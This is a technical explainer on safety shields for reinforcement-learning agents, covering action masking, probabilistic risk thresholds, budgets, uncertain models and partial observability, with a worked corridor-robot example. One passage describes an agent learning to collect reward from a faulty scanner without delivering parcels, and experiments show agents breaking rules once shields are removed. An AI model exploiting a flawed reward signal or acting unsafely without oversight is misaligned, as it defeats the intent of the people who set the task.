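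| How the agent learns from the step | New estimate for "left" | New estimate for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| credits only the executed action | 0.225 | 0 |
| also penalises the proposal by 1 | 0.225 | −0.275 |
| also gives the proposal the same reward | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| credits only the proposal | 0 | 0.225 |

An agent that doesn't know about the shield credits the reward only to the action it proposed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that this breaks the link between an action and its reward, and recommends tying the reward to the action the shield chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the agent's value estimator on the executed action.

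Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options: penalising the proposed action, or giving it the same reward as the action that replaced it. A penalty teaches the agent, without an accident, that the action is unsafe, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid all unsafe actions. With the same reward, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because "right" in cell 2 has the same effect as "left". In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

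The grid experiments suggest that penalties for unsafe proposals can keep an agent from finding the best path. In the 15-by-9 grid, the only agent that found it proposed three actions in order of preference and received no such penalties. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on longer paths. Ranking the actions also speeds up learning, because the agent can update its estimates for several proposals after a single step.

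Removing the shield after training is risky even if the agent received a penalty for each blocked action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in two-player Snake, with a reward that encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent. Some of the shielded agents also received −100 for every blocked action. When the researchers switched the shields off, agents trained with a shield broke the safety rule more often than agents trained without one, even if they had been penalized. The researchers suggest that the penalties may have fallen short because they applied to actions that could lead to a crash later, rather than to those that caused one immediately.

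### How a post-shield chooses a replacement

The simplest post-shields replace an unsafe action with a fixed one, such as "stop", or with a random safe action. If the agent stores an estimate for each action, the shield can instead use the allowed action with the highest estimate. This gives the same result as a pre-shield whose agent picks the best allowed action. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops post-shields for systems whose observations arrive late. These shields choose the replacement that scores highest on a measure of robustness or controllability.

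The convergence argument requires the shield to choose its replacement actions consistently. Alshiekh and colleagues allow random choices, and the probabilities may depend on the environment, the shield's state and the agent's ranking, but they must not change over time.

A safe replacement action can still leave the robot stuck. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a shield that looks ahead. Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that stores the outcomes of past actions and uses them to simulate additional steps. The researchers train the agent first, then use the shield when the agent works in a slightly different environment.

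At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's policy would remain safe over a short horizon set by a number N. If so, the agent acts as usual. If not, the software copies the value estimates for all nearby states and simulates many steps from those states, replacing every unsafe action with a safe one. The simulations gradually adjust the copied estimates to reflect what the agent can achieve with the shield in place. The agent then uses the copy to choose its next action, with some randomness, and the shield checks this action too. At the next step, the software starts again from the original estimates.

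In one test, four new obstacles blocked the route that the agent had learned. An agent without a shield ran into them. With a shield that replaced every unsafe action with "stop", the agent stood in front of the obstacles forever. The predictive shield with N = 0 left the agent in a loop that it had not escaped after 30 steps. With N = 1, the agent reached the goal in about 6 percent more steps than the shortest path, and with N = 2 in about 5 percent more. The longer horizon raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

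In another test, a gate on the agent's route stayed closed until the third step. "Stop" gave the best result because waiting at the gate happened to be the right choice. The predictive shield with N = 1 took about 6 percent longer than the optimum, while a Dyna-Q agent retrained in the new environment took 35 percent longer.

Jin and colleagues claim that their shield leads to optimal behaviour only if the model is complete, the horizon covers everything the agent can reach and nothing in the environment moves by itself. Moving obstacles are difficult because the shield has to account for every place they might be. After three simulated steps, an obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of up to 25 cells, and the test grids had only 36 or 49. In the full cycle, the simulated steps would also have to update u and q, or the copied estimates would refer to the wrong stage of the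 task.

### Which learning algorithms fit

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a different set of actions at each step. Q-learning with a table only needs to restrict the choice of action and the maximum in the update to the allowed actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that suitable versions also exist of deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Its delivery-drone experiments used a masked version of PPO.

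Masking a policy means setting the probabilities of blocked actions to zero and scaling up the rest:

π_m(a) = π(a) / Σ π(b)

where the sum runs over the allowed actions b. If the policy in cell 2 is 0.1 for "left", 0.1 for "stay" and 0.8 for "right", masking gives "left" and "stay" a probability of 0.5 each. The learning algorithm has to use these new probabilities in its updates, because they are the ones that produced the robot's behaviour. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work which shows that policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, still converge with masking.

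Post-shields work with almost any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield. When the shield replaces an action, the algorithm determines whether the agent should credit the proposed action or the executed one. Q-learning can credit the executed action because it can learn from actions that its own policy did not choose. PPO assumes that its data come from its own policy, so it can credit the proposed action and treat the shield as part of the environment, as long as the shield stays in place.

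For continuous actions, a mask has to describe a range rather than a list. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that masks do not transfer easily between discrete and continuous actions, and proposes a transformation that maps the agent's output into the safe set. A post-shield can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Jin and colleagues point out that post-shields often need less computation because they have to find only one safe action rather than all of them. They also report that replacing actions performed best in the benchmark from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

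### Published systems that combine both parts

None of the systems below combines a synthesised shield with a reward machine, but several come close. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, describes one of these, WISEML, which was built for agents that explore unknown environments. WISEML uses small finite-state machines, called monitors, to restrict actions and change rewards.

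A perception component first turns raw observations into higher-level descriptions, much as a labelling function does. The agent proposes an action, and each active monitor checks it against one rule. A monitor in "enforcing" mode can replace the action and change the reward, while one in "shaping" mode changes only the reward. The designer chooses the reward for obeying or breaking each rule. Each rule follows one of four patterns: something is never true, something is always true, one event must come before another, or one event must eventually follow another.

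In WISEML, each monitor also has a context, and a "meta-monitor" switches the monitor on when that context applies. In the corridor example, a designer could write a monitor that forbids moving towards the desk and is active only while the robot has no parcel.

Mallozzi and colleagues tested WISEML in 150 randomly generated grid environments, running each ten times with the system and ten times without it. WISEML blocked every violation, and agents learned up to 55 percent faster with it. The researchers attribute the faster learning to the changed rewards, but comparing runs with and without the whole system does not separate the effect of changing rewards from the effect of blocking actions.

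WISEML differs from this cycle in two ways. Designers write the conditions by hand, as they do for pure-past action masks, so the system does not look ahead automatically. The agent also does not observe the monitors' states, though its neural network has memory and may infer some of the information that u and q would have provided.

den Hengst (2022) uses symbolic planning, which reasons with explicit descriptions of actions and their effects, both to keep the agent safe and to shape its rewards. The combined method learned quickly and clearly outperformed the alternatives in the tests. Safety during and after learning depended on the symbolic part. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), a reward machine expresses detailed driving rules as rewards, within a larger framework for safe and efficient driving.

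Alshiekh and colleagues' grid experiments also resemble the full cycle. Their robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order and received its reward only after visiting them all. This reward depends on history, and a reward machine could produce it with one state for each stage of the route, without changing the shield.

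## Shields that permit a limited risk

The shields described so far block an action if it could lead to a violation, however unlikely. This can make a task very slow. The corridor robot may not move right from cell 2, so it can reach the desk only by sliding there from cell 1. Let E₀, E₁ and E₂ be the expected number of steps to the desk from cells 0, 1 and 2 when the robot moves right in cells 0 and 1 and left in cell 2. Then

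E₂ = 1 + E₁

E₁ = 1 + 0.9 E₂

E₀ = 1 + 0.9 E₁ + 0.1 E₂

The first two equations give E₁ = 19 and E₂ = 20, so a delivery from cell 0 takes 20.1 steps on average. A robot that walked straight to the desk would need two or three.

Randomness can also make absolute safety impossible. Suppose a worn motor turns the robot's chosen action into "right" one time in a hundred. Every action at the desk can then end in the stairwell, so synthesis deletes cell 3. It then deletes cell 2, where a fault leads to cell 3 or 4, followed by cells 1 and 0. No winning region remains, so no absolute shield exists. For such cases, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) proposed shields that allow a small probability of violation.

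### The risk of an action

Recall that an action's risk is the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Over the next h steps, this is

risk_h(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. V_h(s) is the lowest probability of a violation that any behaviour can achieve within h steps of s. It is 1 if s is already forbidden. In all other states, V₀(s) is 0 and V_h(s) is the smallest risk_h(s, a) among the available actions. If the safety rule depends on history, s also includes the state of the safety automaton.

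For the robot with a sound motor, "right" in cell 2 again has a risk of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. "Right" at the desk has a risk of 1, and all other actions outside the stairwell have a risk of 0.

An absolute threshold allows every action whose risk is at or below a fixed number. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot may move right in cell 2. Any lower threshold blocks the move, which makes the shield equivalent to the absolute shield, with its 20.1 steps.

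Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead, which compares each action with the safest one available. The shield allows action a if

k · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk in s

where k is between 0 and 1. A higher k makes the shield stricter. At k = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at k = 0 it blocks nothing. This suits situations in which every action carries some risk. But if one action is perfectly safe, the right-hand side is 0, and the shield blocks all risky actions for any k above 0. A relative threshold therefore cannot make the sound robot's deliveries any faster.

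### How far to look ahead, and what to do when every action is too risky

With the worn motor, the risk of each action at the desk depends on the horizon h:

| Steps ahead | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 1 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Left" and "stay" seem equally risky over one step, but "left" is better over two because it takes the robot away from the stairwell before the next fault. With no limit on the horizon, the comparison is useless, since a long enough run is certain to include a series of faults that ends in a fall. Jansen and colleagues note that the long-run probability of a violation is often 1, and that errors in a learned model accumulate over longer horizons. A short horizon also lets the software ignore anything too far away to matter, but the shield may not detect a danger until it is too late to avoid it.

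If the absolute threshold is 0.005, no action at the desk meets it. TempestPy labels such a state dangerous and allows only the least risky actions. With a horizon of two steps, the only such action here is "left". A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, because the safest action passes for every k. With the same horizon, k = 0.5 allows both "left" and "stay", while k = 0.6 allows only "left".

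Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps. They learned the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes and left the dots that Pac-Man collects out of the safety model. This reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Computing the shield for the largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core. When the agent stopped making progress, the software temporarily lowered k to allow more actions.

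In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84 percent of its training games with the shield and 4 percent without it. With three ghosts, it won 7 percent with the shield and 1 percent without it. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games either way, though the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The researchers explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop several ghosts from encircling Pac-Man.

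### How small risks add up

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the agent always moves right until it delivers the parcel or falls. From cell 0, it can reach cell 2 directly, with probability 0.1, or through cell 1, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It therefore visits cell 2 with probability 0.91 and falls from there with probability

0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091

An attempt now takes only 2.81 steps on average, including attempts that end in a fall. The trips back to cell 0 are safe, so the robot survives ten deliveries with probability 0.909¹⁰, or about 0.39. It is more likely to fall than to complete all ten, although the shield never allowed an action with a risk above 0.1.

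The risk formula assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield does not enforce this. The next time the robot reaches cell 2, the shield again calculates the risk as if this were the last risky action. Limiting the risk of each action therefore does not usefully limit the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They consider a stricter calculation, which assumes the worst choices after each action, but warn that it could leave the agent with too few actions, or none.

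*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also shows that a small threshold does not eliminate violations. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents crossing slippery ground beside lava soon earned high rewards but still fell into the lava a few times during training. A threshold of 0 was possible in another test, where the agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively.

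### Why a shield has to give something up

Designers usually want to limit the probability of a violation over a whole run. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that an absolute shield can make every agent safe without ever interfering with an agent that is already safe. They also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can do both.

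The proof uses a very small model, which we can picture as a building with a lift. The lift takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has a safe door and a dangerous door that leads straight into a stairwell, where the robot falls. The probability of a fall must be at most 0.5. A robot that uses the dangerous door only on floor 1, or only on floor 2, meets this limit exactly, but one that uses it on both floors always falls.

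Suppose the robot is on floor 1 and the agent chooses the dangerous door. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done on floor 2. If it blocks the door, it may interfere with a safe agent. If it allows the dangerous door on floor 1, it has to block the one on floor 2, which interferes with the agent that takes risks only there.

Heck and colleagues describe two simple shields that each make one of these mistakes. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the run did not go. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of having reached it:

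Σ P(path so far) · (risk of the choice − lowest available risk)

The shield allows a choice if the total stays within the limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it can allow an unsafe one.

Suppose the corridor robot has a limit of 0.1 for a run of several deliveries and moves right whenever it can. If it reaches cell 2 through cell 1, its first gamble adds 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, so the shield allows it. A second gamble on the same route would raise the total to about 0.14, so the shield blocks it. But a robot that slid past cell 1 on its first delivery has used only 0.01, and one that slid from cell 1 to the desk has used nothing. The shield allows both of them further gambles. Even if we count only the robot's first arrival in cell 2 on each delivery, the first delivery adds 0.091 to the probability of a fall and the second adds about 0.024,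 so the total is at least 0.114, which is above the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It allows a risky action only after the agent has ruled out enough danger through earlier choices. This keeps every agent within the risk limit. In the corridor, however, an agent can always go back and jump down the stairwell later, so no choice rules out any danger. The pessimistic shield therefore allows only actions with no risk, as the absolute shield does.

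### Building a shield from what the agent tries

Some shields between these extremes keep the risk within the limit but could not allow any more behaviour without exceeding it. Heck and colleagues call these shields saturated. In the building with the lift, one saturated shield allows the dangerous door only on floor 1, and another only on floor 2. A third allows it on either floor with probability one half. The researchers prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

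The first version of the shield allows only the safest actions. The software then goes through a record of what the agent has tried to do and tentatively allows each choice in turn. It computes the highest probability of a violation that any agent could cause under the more permissive shield, and keeps the change only if that probability is within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice early in the record can use up some of the permitted risk that a more useful one would have needed.

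The record can come from earlier runs or grow during training. If it grows during training, the shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield within an episode would be unsafe. The shield would allow the dangerous door on floor 1 and again on floor 2 because the agent had proposed it there, so an agent that always chose the dangerous door would always fall.

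The researchers tested their shields in two delivery-drone environments, a small slippery grid, and a power-management task. The table shows results from the smaller drone environment for an agent that ignored safety. Without a shield, this agent broke the rule with probability 0.24. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Shield | Violations, limit 0.05 | Allowed | Violations, limit 0.2 | Allowed |
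|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | 0 | 21% | 0 | 21% |
| threshold on the added risk of each action | 0.001 | 21% | 0.240 | 100% |
| built during training | 0.049 | 25% | 0.160 | 54% |
| built from earlier runs | 0.050 | 26% | 0.200 | 66% |
| built from earlier runs, without memory | 0 | 21% | 0.054 | 24% |

The threshold shield was nearly as strict as the absolute shield at one setting and allowed everything at the other. In the power-management task, it allowed everything even at the lowest limit, 0.01, and the agent that ignored safety broke the rule with probability 0.479. The shields built from the agent's choices kept the risk within their limits, but they also restricted some agents that needed no shield. Without a shield, a cautious drone agent would have broken the rule with probability 0.014, but with a limit of 0.2 the shield built during training still allowed only 81 percent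 of its choices.

These shields need a complete model with exact probabilities. They also need data, and in most tests they came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. The shield built during training handled at least 700 queries per second, compared with more than 2,000 for the absolute shield, and used up to about 430 megabytes of memory. The comparison measures allowed actions and safety but not reward, so it does not show how much the extra freedom helps a learning agent.

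### Carrying a budget from step to step

The impossibility proof relies on the shield seeing only one path. An agent that declares in advance how much risk it wants to take on each branch gives the shield the missing information. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* works in this way. The shield's memory contains a violation budget y, the probability of a violation that the agent may still cause. With each action, the agent also proposes a budget y(s′) for every possible next state. The shield allows the choice if

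Σ p(s′ | s, a) · y(s′) ≤ y

and each y(s′) is at least as large as the unavoidable risk in s′. If the agent chooses at random between several actions, the left-hand side is the average over those actions.

A forbidden state needs a budget of 1, because the violation has already happened there. Since the average budget can't rise, the probability of reaching a forbidden state can't exceed the initial budget.

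Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.1 in cell 2. If it moves right, the stairwell needs a budget of 1, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the sum. The budget at the desk must therefore be 0, so if the robot arrives safely, it has to make all its later deliveries by the slow route. If it instead slides from cell 1 to the desk, it can keep its 0.1 for another delivery.

With only 0.05 of allowed risk left in cell 2, the robot can't choose "right" with probability 1, but it can choose "right" and "left" with probability 0.5 each. The average risk is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The shield restricts the probabilities of the agent's actions rather than just removing some actions entirely.

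In the building with the lift, an agent that wants to use the dangerous door on floor 1 can now assign a budget of 1 to that floor and 0 to floor 2 before the lift moves, which gives the required average of 0.5. Another agent can do the reverse, and the same shield allows both plans. The paper proves that every agent that follows the shield is safe. If the shield's estimate of the unavoidable risk is exact, the agent can also earn as much reward as the best safe policy.

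If the shield uses a simplified model, this second result also requires each sequence of simplified states and actions to correspond to only one sequence in the real environment. Otherwise, a policy could depend on details that the model omits, and the shield might be unable to confirm that the policy is safe.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

The budget calculation above uses the true probability of a slide. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces that probability with an interval calculated from samples. At each step, the shield uses the most harmful probabilities within the intervals.

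In the earlier example, the designers watched the robot move right from cell 2 twenty times and never saw it slide. A shield based on their best estimate would treat the move as completely safe. The paper's Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a slide ranges from 0 to about 0.17 at 95 percent confidence, which includes the true value of 0.1. A shield using the upper end would count the move as a risk of 0.17, so a robot with a risk budget of 0.1 could not choose it with certainty. After 200 slides in 2,000 moves, the upper end falls to about 0.114. With the same budget, the robot could then choose "right" with probability 0.88 and "left" otherwise.

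The model contains many such intervals, and the guarantee holds only if all of them are correct. The paper sets the error rate of each interval so that the whole model is correct with high confidence, 95 percent in the experiments. When the model is correct, the shield keeps the agent within its limit both during and after learning.

Samples alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible. Even if the robot never jumps from cell 0 into the stairwell in thousands of moves, the interval for the probability of that event still extends above 0. The designers must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.05 and the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than 0.95, any other outcome would have a probability below the minimum, so it can be ruled out.

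The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required level of safety in every test where the software could build them. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man. Where a shield existed, small samples made it too cautious and reduced the agent's reward. With more samples, rewards came close to those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

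With small samples, agents using shields based on best estimates often earned more reward but frequently exceeded the risk limit. The safety measurements are rough because each came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence. The method needs a simulator or earlier data that cover every action in every state. On a physical robot, sampling the action "right" at the desk would mean repeatedly driving the robot down the stairs.

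### Rules about future safety

A limit on the total probability of a violation leaves open how that risk is distributed. Suppose a robot has a 20 percent chance of entering a damaged corridor, where it falls half the time. Its total risk of falling is 10 percent. The designers may accept that total but still not want the robot to enter places where it is this likely to fall.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a 2026 conference paper, present a shield for such requirements. One rule in their experiments reads

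P≥0.9( G P≥0.6( G ¬unsafe ) )

The agent must have at least a 90 percent chance of always remaining in states from which it has at least a 60 percent chance of staying safe forever. The robot in the example breaks this rule because it has a 20 percent chance of entering a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is only 50 percent. The researchers suggest that a person might want to take control in such states.

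SC2 adds a counter to the agent's state for each probability in the rule. A counter records the probability with which the agent must still satisfy the corresponding part of the rule, so for a simple limit it equals one minus the violation budget. At each step, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and new counters for the possible next states. Until the outcome is settled, the average of the new counters must be at least as large as the old counter. For example, with a counter of 0.95 in cell 2, the agent cannot move right with probability 1, because the new counters would average 0.9, but it can move right or left with equal probability.

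If a neural network proposes a choice that breaks these conditions, SC2 mixes it with a choice already known to satisfy them. For example, if the network proposes "right" with certainty in cell 2, SC2 can give "right" and "left" equal probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the rule throughout training and afterwards. They also prove that the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the rule, though a learning algorithm may not find it.

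Both proofs assume a known model. Before training, the software must compute which combinations of counters are achievable in each state, and each probability in the rule adds a number to track. The largest test, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even after the researchers removed the coins from the safety model. They compared rewards under the rule above and under a looser rule that replaces 0.9 with 0.5, but did not compare SC2 with other shields or report measured violation rates.

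### What counts as one run

The limits in these three works apply to a single run from its starting state. If every training episode is a separate run with a limit of 0.1, a thousand episodes may include about a hundred falls. To keep the robot's total risk over ten deliveries within 0.1, the designers can treat all ten as one run and not reset the risk budget when the reward machine returns to "empty-handed". They could also treat each delivery as a separate run with a limit of 0.01, because ten such risks add up to at most 0.1.

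None of these three works uses a reward machine. In the cycle described earlier, the budget would be part of the shield's state q, and the agent would have to observe it along with u. A table of estimates can't hold a separate entry for every possible budget. SC2 and the robust shield instead use PPO with a neural network, but PPO can't use counterfactual updates because they require an off-policy algorithm. An off-policy method for continuous choices could allow these updates, since the budget conditions do not depend on u.

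## Hidden states, wrong labels and tampering

Every guarantee so far has assumed correct labels. On a physical robot, the labelling function relies on cameras, scanners and position sensors, all of which make mistakes and miss things. The reward machine receives only the labels, so it cannot detect a wrong one. A shield also has a model, which lets it detect some wrong labels but not others.

### What one wrong label does

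Suppose the robot is in cell 1 without a parcel, and its scanner mistakes a sticker on the wall for the parcel shelf. The label then contains "at the pickup", so the reward machine moves from "empty-handed" to "carrying". On its next move the robot slides to the desk, and the machine outputs a reward of 1 although there is no parcel. The machine then returns to "empty-handed", which happens to be correct, so the error lasts only until the robot reaches the desk. In a machine with terminal states, a false label could end the task permanently.

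A recurring fault does more damage because the agent learns from it. If the scanner misreads the sticker every time, the robot can earn a reward for each trip between cell 1 and the desk, and it has no reason to visit cell 0 again. Its returns are high even though it delivers no parcels. Even if the scanner misreads the sticker only half the time, waiting in cell 1 for a false pickup is slightly faster than fetching a real parcel. Waiting takes 2 steps on average, compared with 2.1 to fetch a parcel and return to cell 1.

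A wrong label that had no effect during the run can still introduce errors into counterfactual updates. If the scanner wrongly reports "at the desk" in cell 1 while the robot is empty-handed, the reward machine outputs 0. But the software also computes the reward for the same label in the "carrying" state, and records a reward of 1.

A wrong position reading can make the shield allow a dangerous action. Suppose the robot moves right from cell 0 and slides to cell 2, but the sensor reports cell 1. The model accepts this reading because cell 1 is the usual outcome of the move. The shield therefore allows "right", and the robot has a one-in-ten chance of falling down the stairwell. If it reaches the desk instead, the next correct reading does not reveal the error, because a robot in cell 1 could also have slid to the desk.

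Other wrong readings contradict the model, for example when the robot stays in cell 2 but the next reading places it in cell 1. The standard construction allows every action after such a contradiction, so a single sensor error could disable the shield for the rest of the run. Stopping the robot or discarding the reading would be safer.

### The set of states the robot might be in

A sensor can also be accurate but unable to distinguish two states. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute shields for this case. They describe the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP with an added probability O(z | s) of each observation z in each state s. Their shield works with the belief support, B, which is the set of all states the environment could be in, given the actions and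 observations so far. After an action a and an observation z, a state estimator computes the new set

B′ = { s′ : p(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in B.

Suppose the corridor robot's sensor recognises the pickup and the desk but cannot distinguish cell 1 from cell 2. After a move right from cell 0, B is {1, 2}. "Right" is unsafe in cell 2, so the shield blocks it even if the robot is in cell 1. The robot can find out where it is by moving left, since the sensor can distinguish cell 0 from cell 1. If it is back in cell 0, it has to start again. If it is in cell 1, the shield allows "right", and from then on each observation determines the robot's cell.

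This makes deliveries much slower. A robot that knows it is in cell 1 needs 19 steps on average, as before. The average from cell 0, E, now satisfies

E = 0.9 (2 + E) + 0.1 (2 + 19)

which gives 39 steps, compared with 20.1 for a robot that always knows its cell.

The shield also has to look ahead with whole sets of states. Suppose a cart that cannot stop is in one of two doorways. The only safe turn is left in the first doorway and right in the second. No action is safe in both, so the shield must keep the cart from entering either doorway unless the two can be told apart. The software therefore solves the game from the earlier section with belief supports in place of single states. An environment with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 of these sets. That is 31 for the corridor but about 137 billion for 37 states, the size of the smallest environment in Carr and colleagues' experiments.

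The belief support does not depend on probabilities, so the designers only need to know which transitions and observations are possible. As with the models described earlier, listing too many makes the shield stricter, and omitting a real one can make it unsafe. Carr and colleagues also require that the agent can always reach its goal, which keeps it out of dead ends. This second requirement needs the exact set of possible transitions. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will then reach the goal with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

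The same method can handle sensor errors if the model lists them. If the position sensor may be off by one cell, the designers give each cell three possible readings. When the robot slides from cell 0 to cell 2 and the sensor reports cell 1, B is {1, 2} and the shield blocks "right". As with any adversarial model, even very rare errors restrict the robot.

### Experiments with belief supports

Carr and colleagues tested their shield in six grid environments with 37 to 5,976 states. In one, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery had to cross the grid without running out of power. In another, the agent had to escape from a faster robot that it could see only at close range. A solver for logical constraints took between 2 seconds and just under 3 minutes to compute each shield.

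The shield helped most in a maze of traps where the agent did not know its starting position or how far each move would take it. An agent choosing random actions crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit in about 47 steps with it, so even an untrained agent received the reward. In the escape task, the shield raised the share of episodes in which random actions reached the exit from about 1 percent to 8 percent, but training with it improved the agent only slightly. The shield often did not restrict the agent in this task, and many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely.

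In the rover task, the shield could reduce the reward. An unshielded rover often reached its goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded rover went back to recharge. In very short episodes the shielded rover never reached the goal, but this disadvantage disappeared as episodes got longer.

In the maze, shielding helped agents more than information about the hidden state did. A shielded agent that received only the raw observations did far better than an unshielded agent that received the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed.

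They also tested removing the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. In one version they switched it off all at once. In the other they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent sometimes experienced the consequences of unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them. The table gives the number of violations in 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six environments. An episode can contain at most one violation.

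| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The paper's abstract says agents "remain safe" after initial learning with a shield, but agents whose shield was removed all at once broke the rule in about 10 percent of later episodes. Removing it gradually reduced this to 0.1 percent, a large improvement but no guarantee of safety. Here, agents trained with a shield did better without it than agents that had never had one, whereas in the Snake experiments described earlier they did worse. The effect of removing a shield therefore seems to depend on the task and the training.

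### Splitting a large shield into smaller ones

The number of belief supports grows so quickly that a single shield soon requires too much computation. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* divides the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can check whether a move out of the part is safe. If the goal lies in another part, the agent's local goal is to cross into a neighbouring part from which it can continue towards the goal.

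During a run, each small shield tracks the possible states in its own part. The agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. For example, if the robot could be on either side of a border, the shields for both sides must allow the move.

| Environment | One shield | Several small shields |
|---|---|---|
| trap maze, 37 states | 1 s | 2 s |
| trap maze, 101 states | 598 s | 55 s |
| trap maze, 401 states | not finished | 1,605 s |
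| rover, 1,201 states | 816 s | 150 s |
| rover, 4,609 states | not finished | 860 s |
| interception, 9,690 states | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| interception, 49,235 states | not finished | 4,601 s |

Splitting brought no benefit in the smallest maze, but it made the computation about 11 times faster in the maze with 101 states. The researchers stopped any computation that took longer than 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. They claim that their method can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but the sizes they list support a smaller figure. In the trap maze, rover and interception tasks, the largest environment solved with several shields had at most about five times as many states as the largest one solved with a single shield. They give no full state count for the largest version of the escape task.

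Agents with several shields committed no violations, but they learned a little more slowly in small environments. They succeeded in 75 percent of training episodes, compared with 90 percent for agents with one shield and 25 percent for agents with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95 percent of episodes, and unshielded agents in 40 percent.

The paper proves that actions allowed by all the shields never lead to a forbidden state, but not that such an action always exists. If the two doorways in the cart example belonged to different parts, one shield would allow only "left" and the other only "right". The researchers chose the divisions by hand, but they suggest that software could find them by looking for regions with few connections to each other.

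### Keeping probabilities over the machine's states

For rewards, the worst case matters less than the average, so an agent can work with probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study agents that know the reward machine but cannot be sure of the labels. The true labels determine the rewards during training, so a false label cannot produce a reward in this setting and can only mislead the agent about the machine's state u. After training, the agent has to work without the true labels.

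The simplest method accepts the most likely label at each step and updates u as usual. A mistake then carries over into later estimates of u. A second method assigns a probability b(u) to each machine state and updates it by

b′(u) = Σ b(ū) · P(l)

where P(l) is the estimated probability of label l, and the sum runs over all combinations of an old state ū and a label l for which δ_u(ū, l) = u.

This calculation can be wrong because it treats repeated observations as independent. Li and colleagues give the example of a mining robot that digs in a place with a 30 percent chance of containing gold. After one attempt, the formula gives a probability of 0.3 that the robot has gold. After a second attempt in the same place, it gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after ten attempts about 0.97. The probability should stay at 0.3, because the place either contains gold or doesn't.

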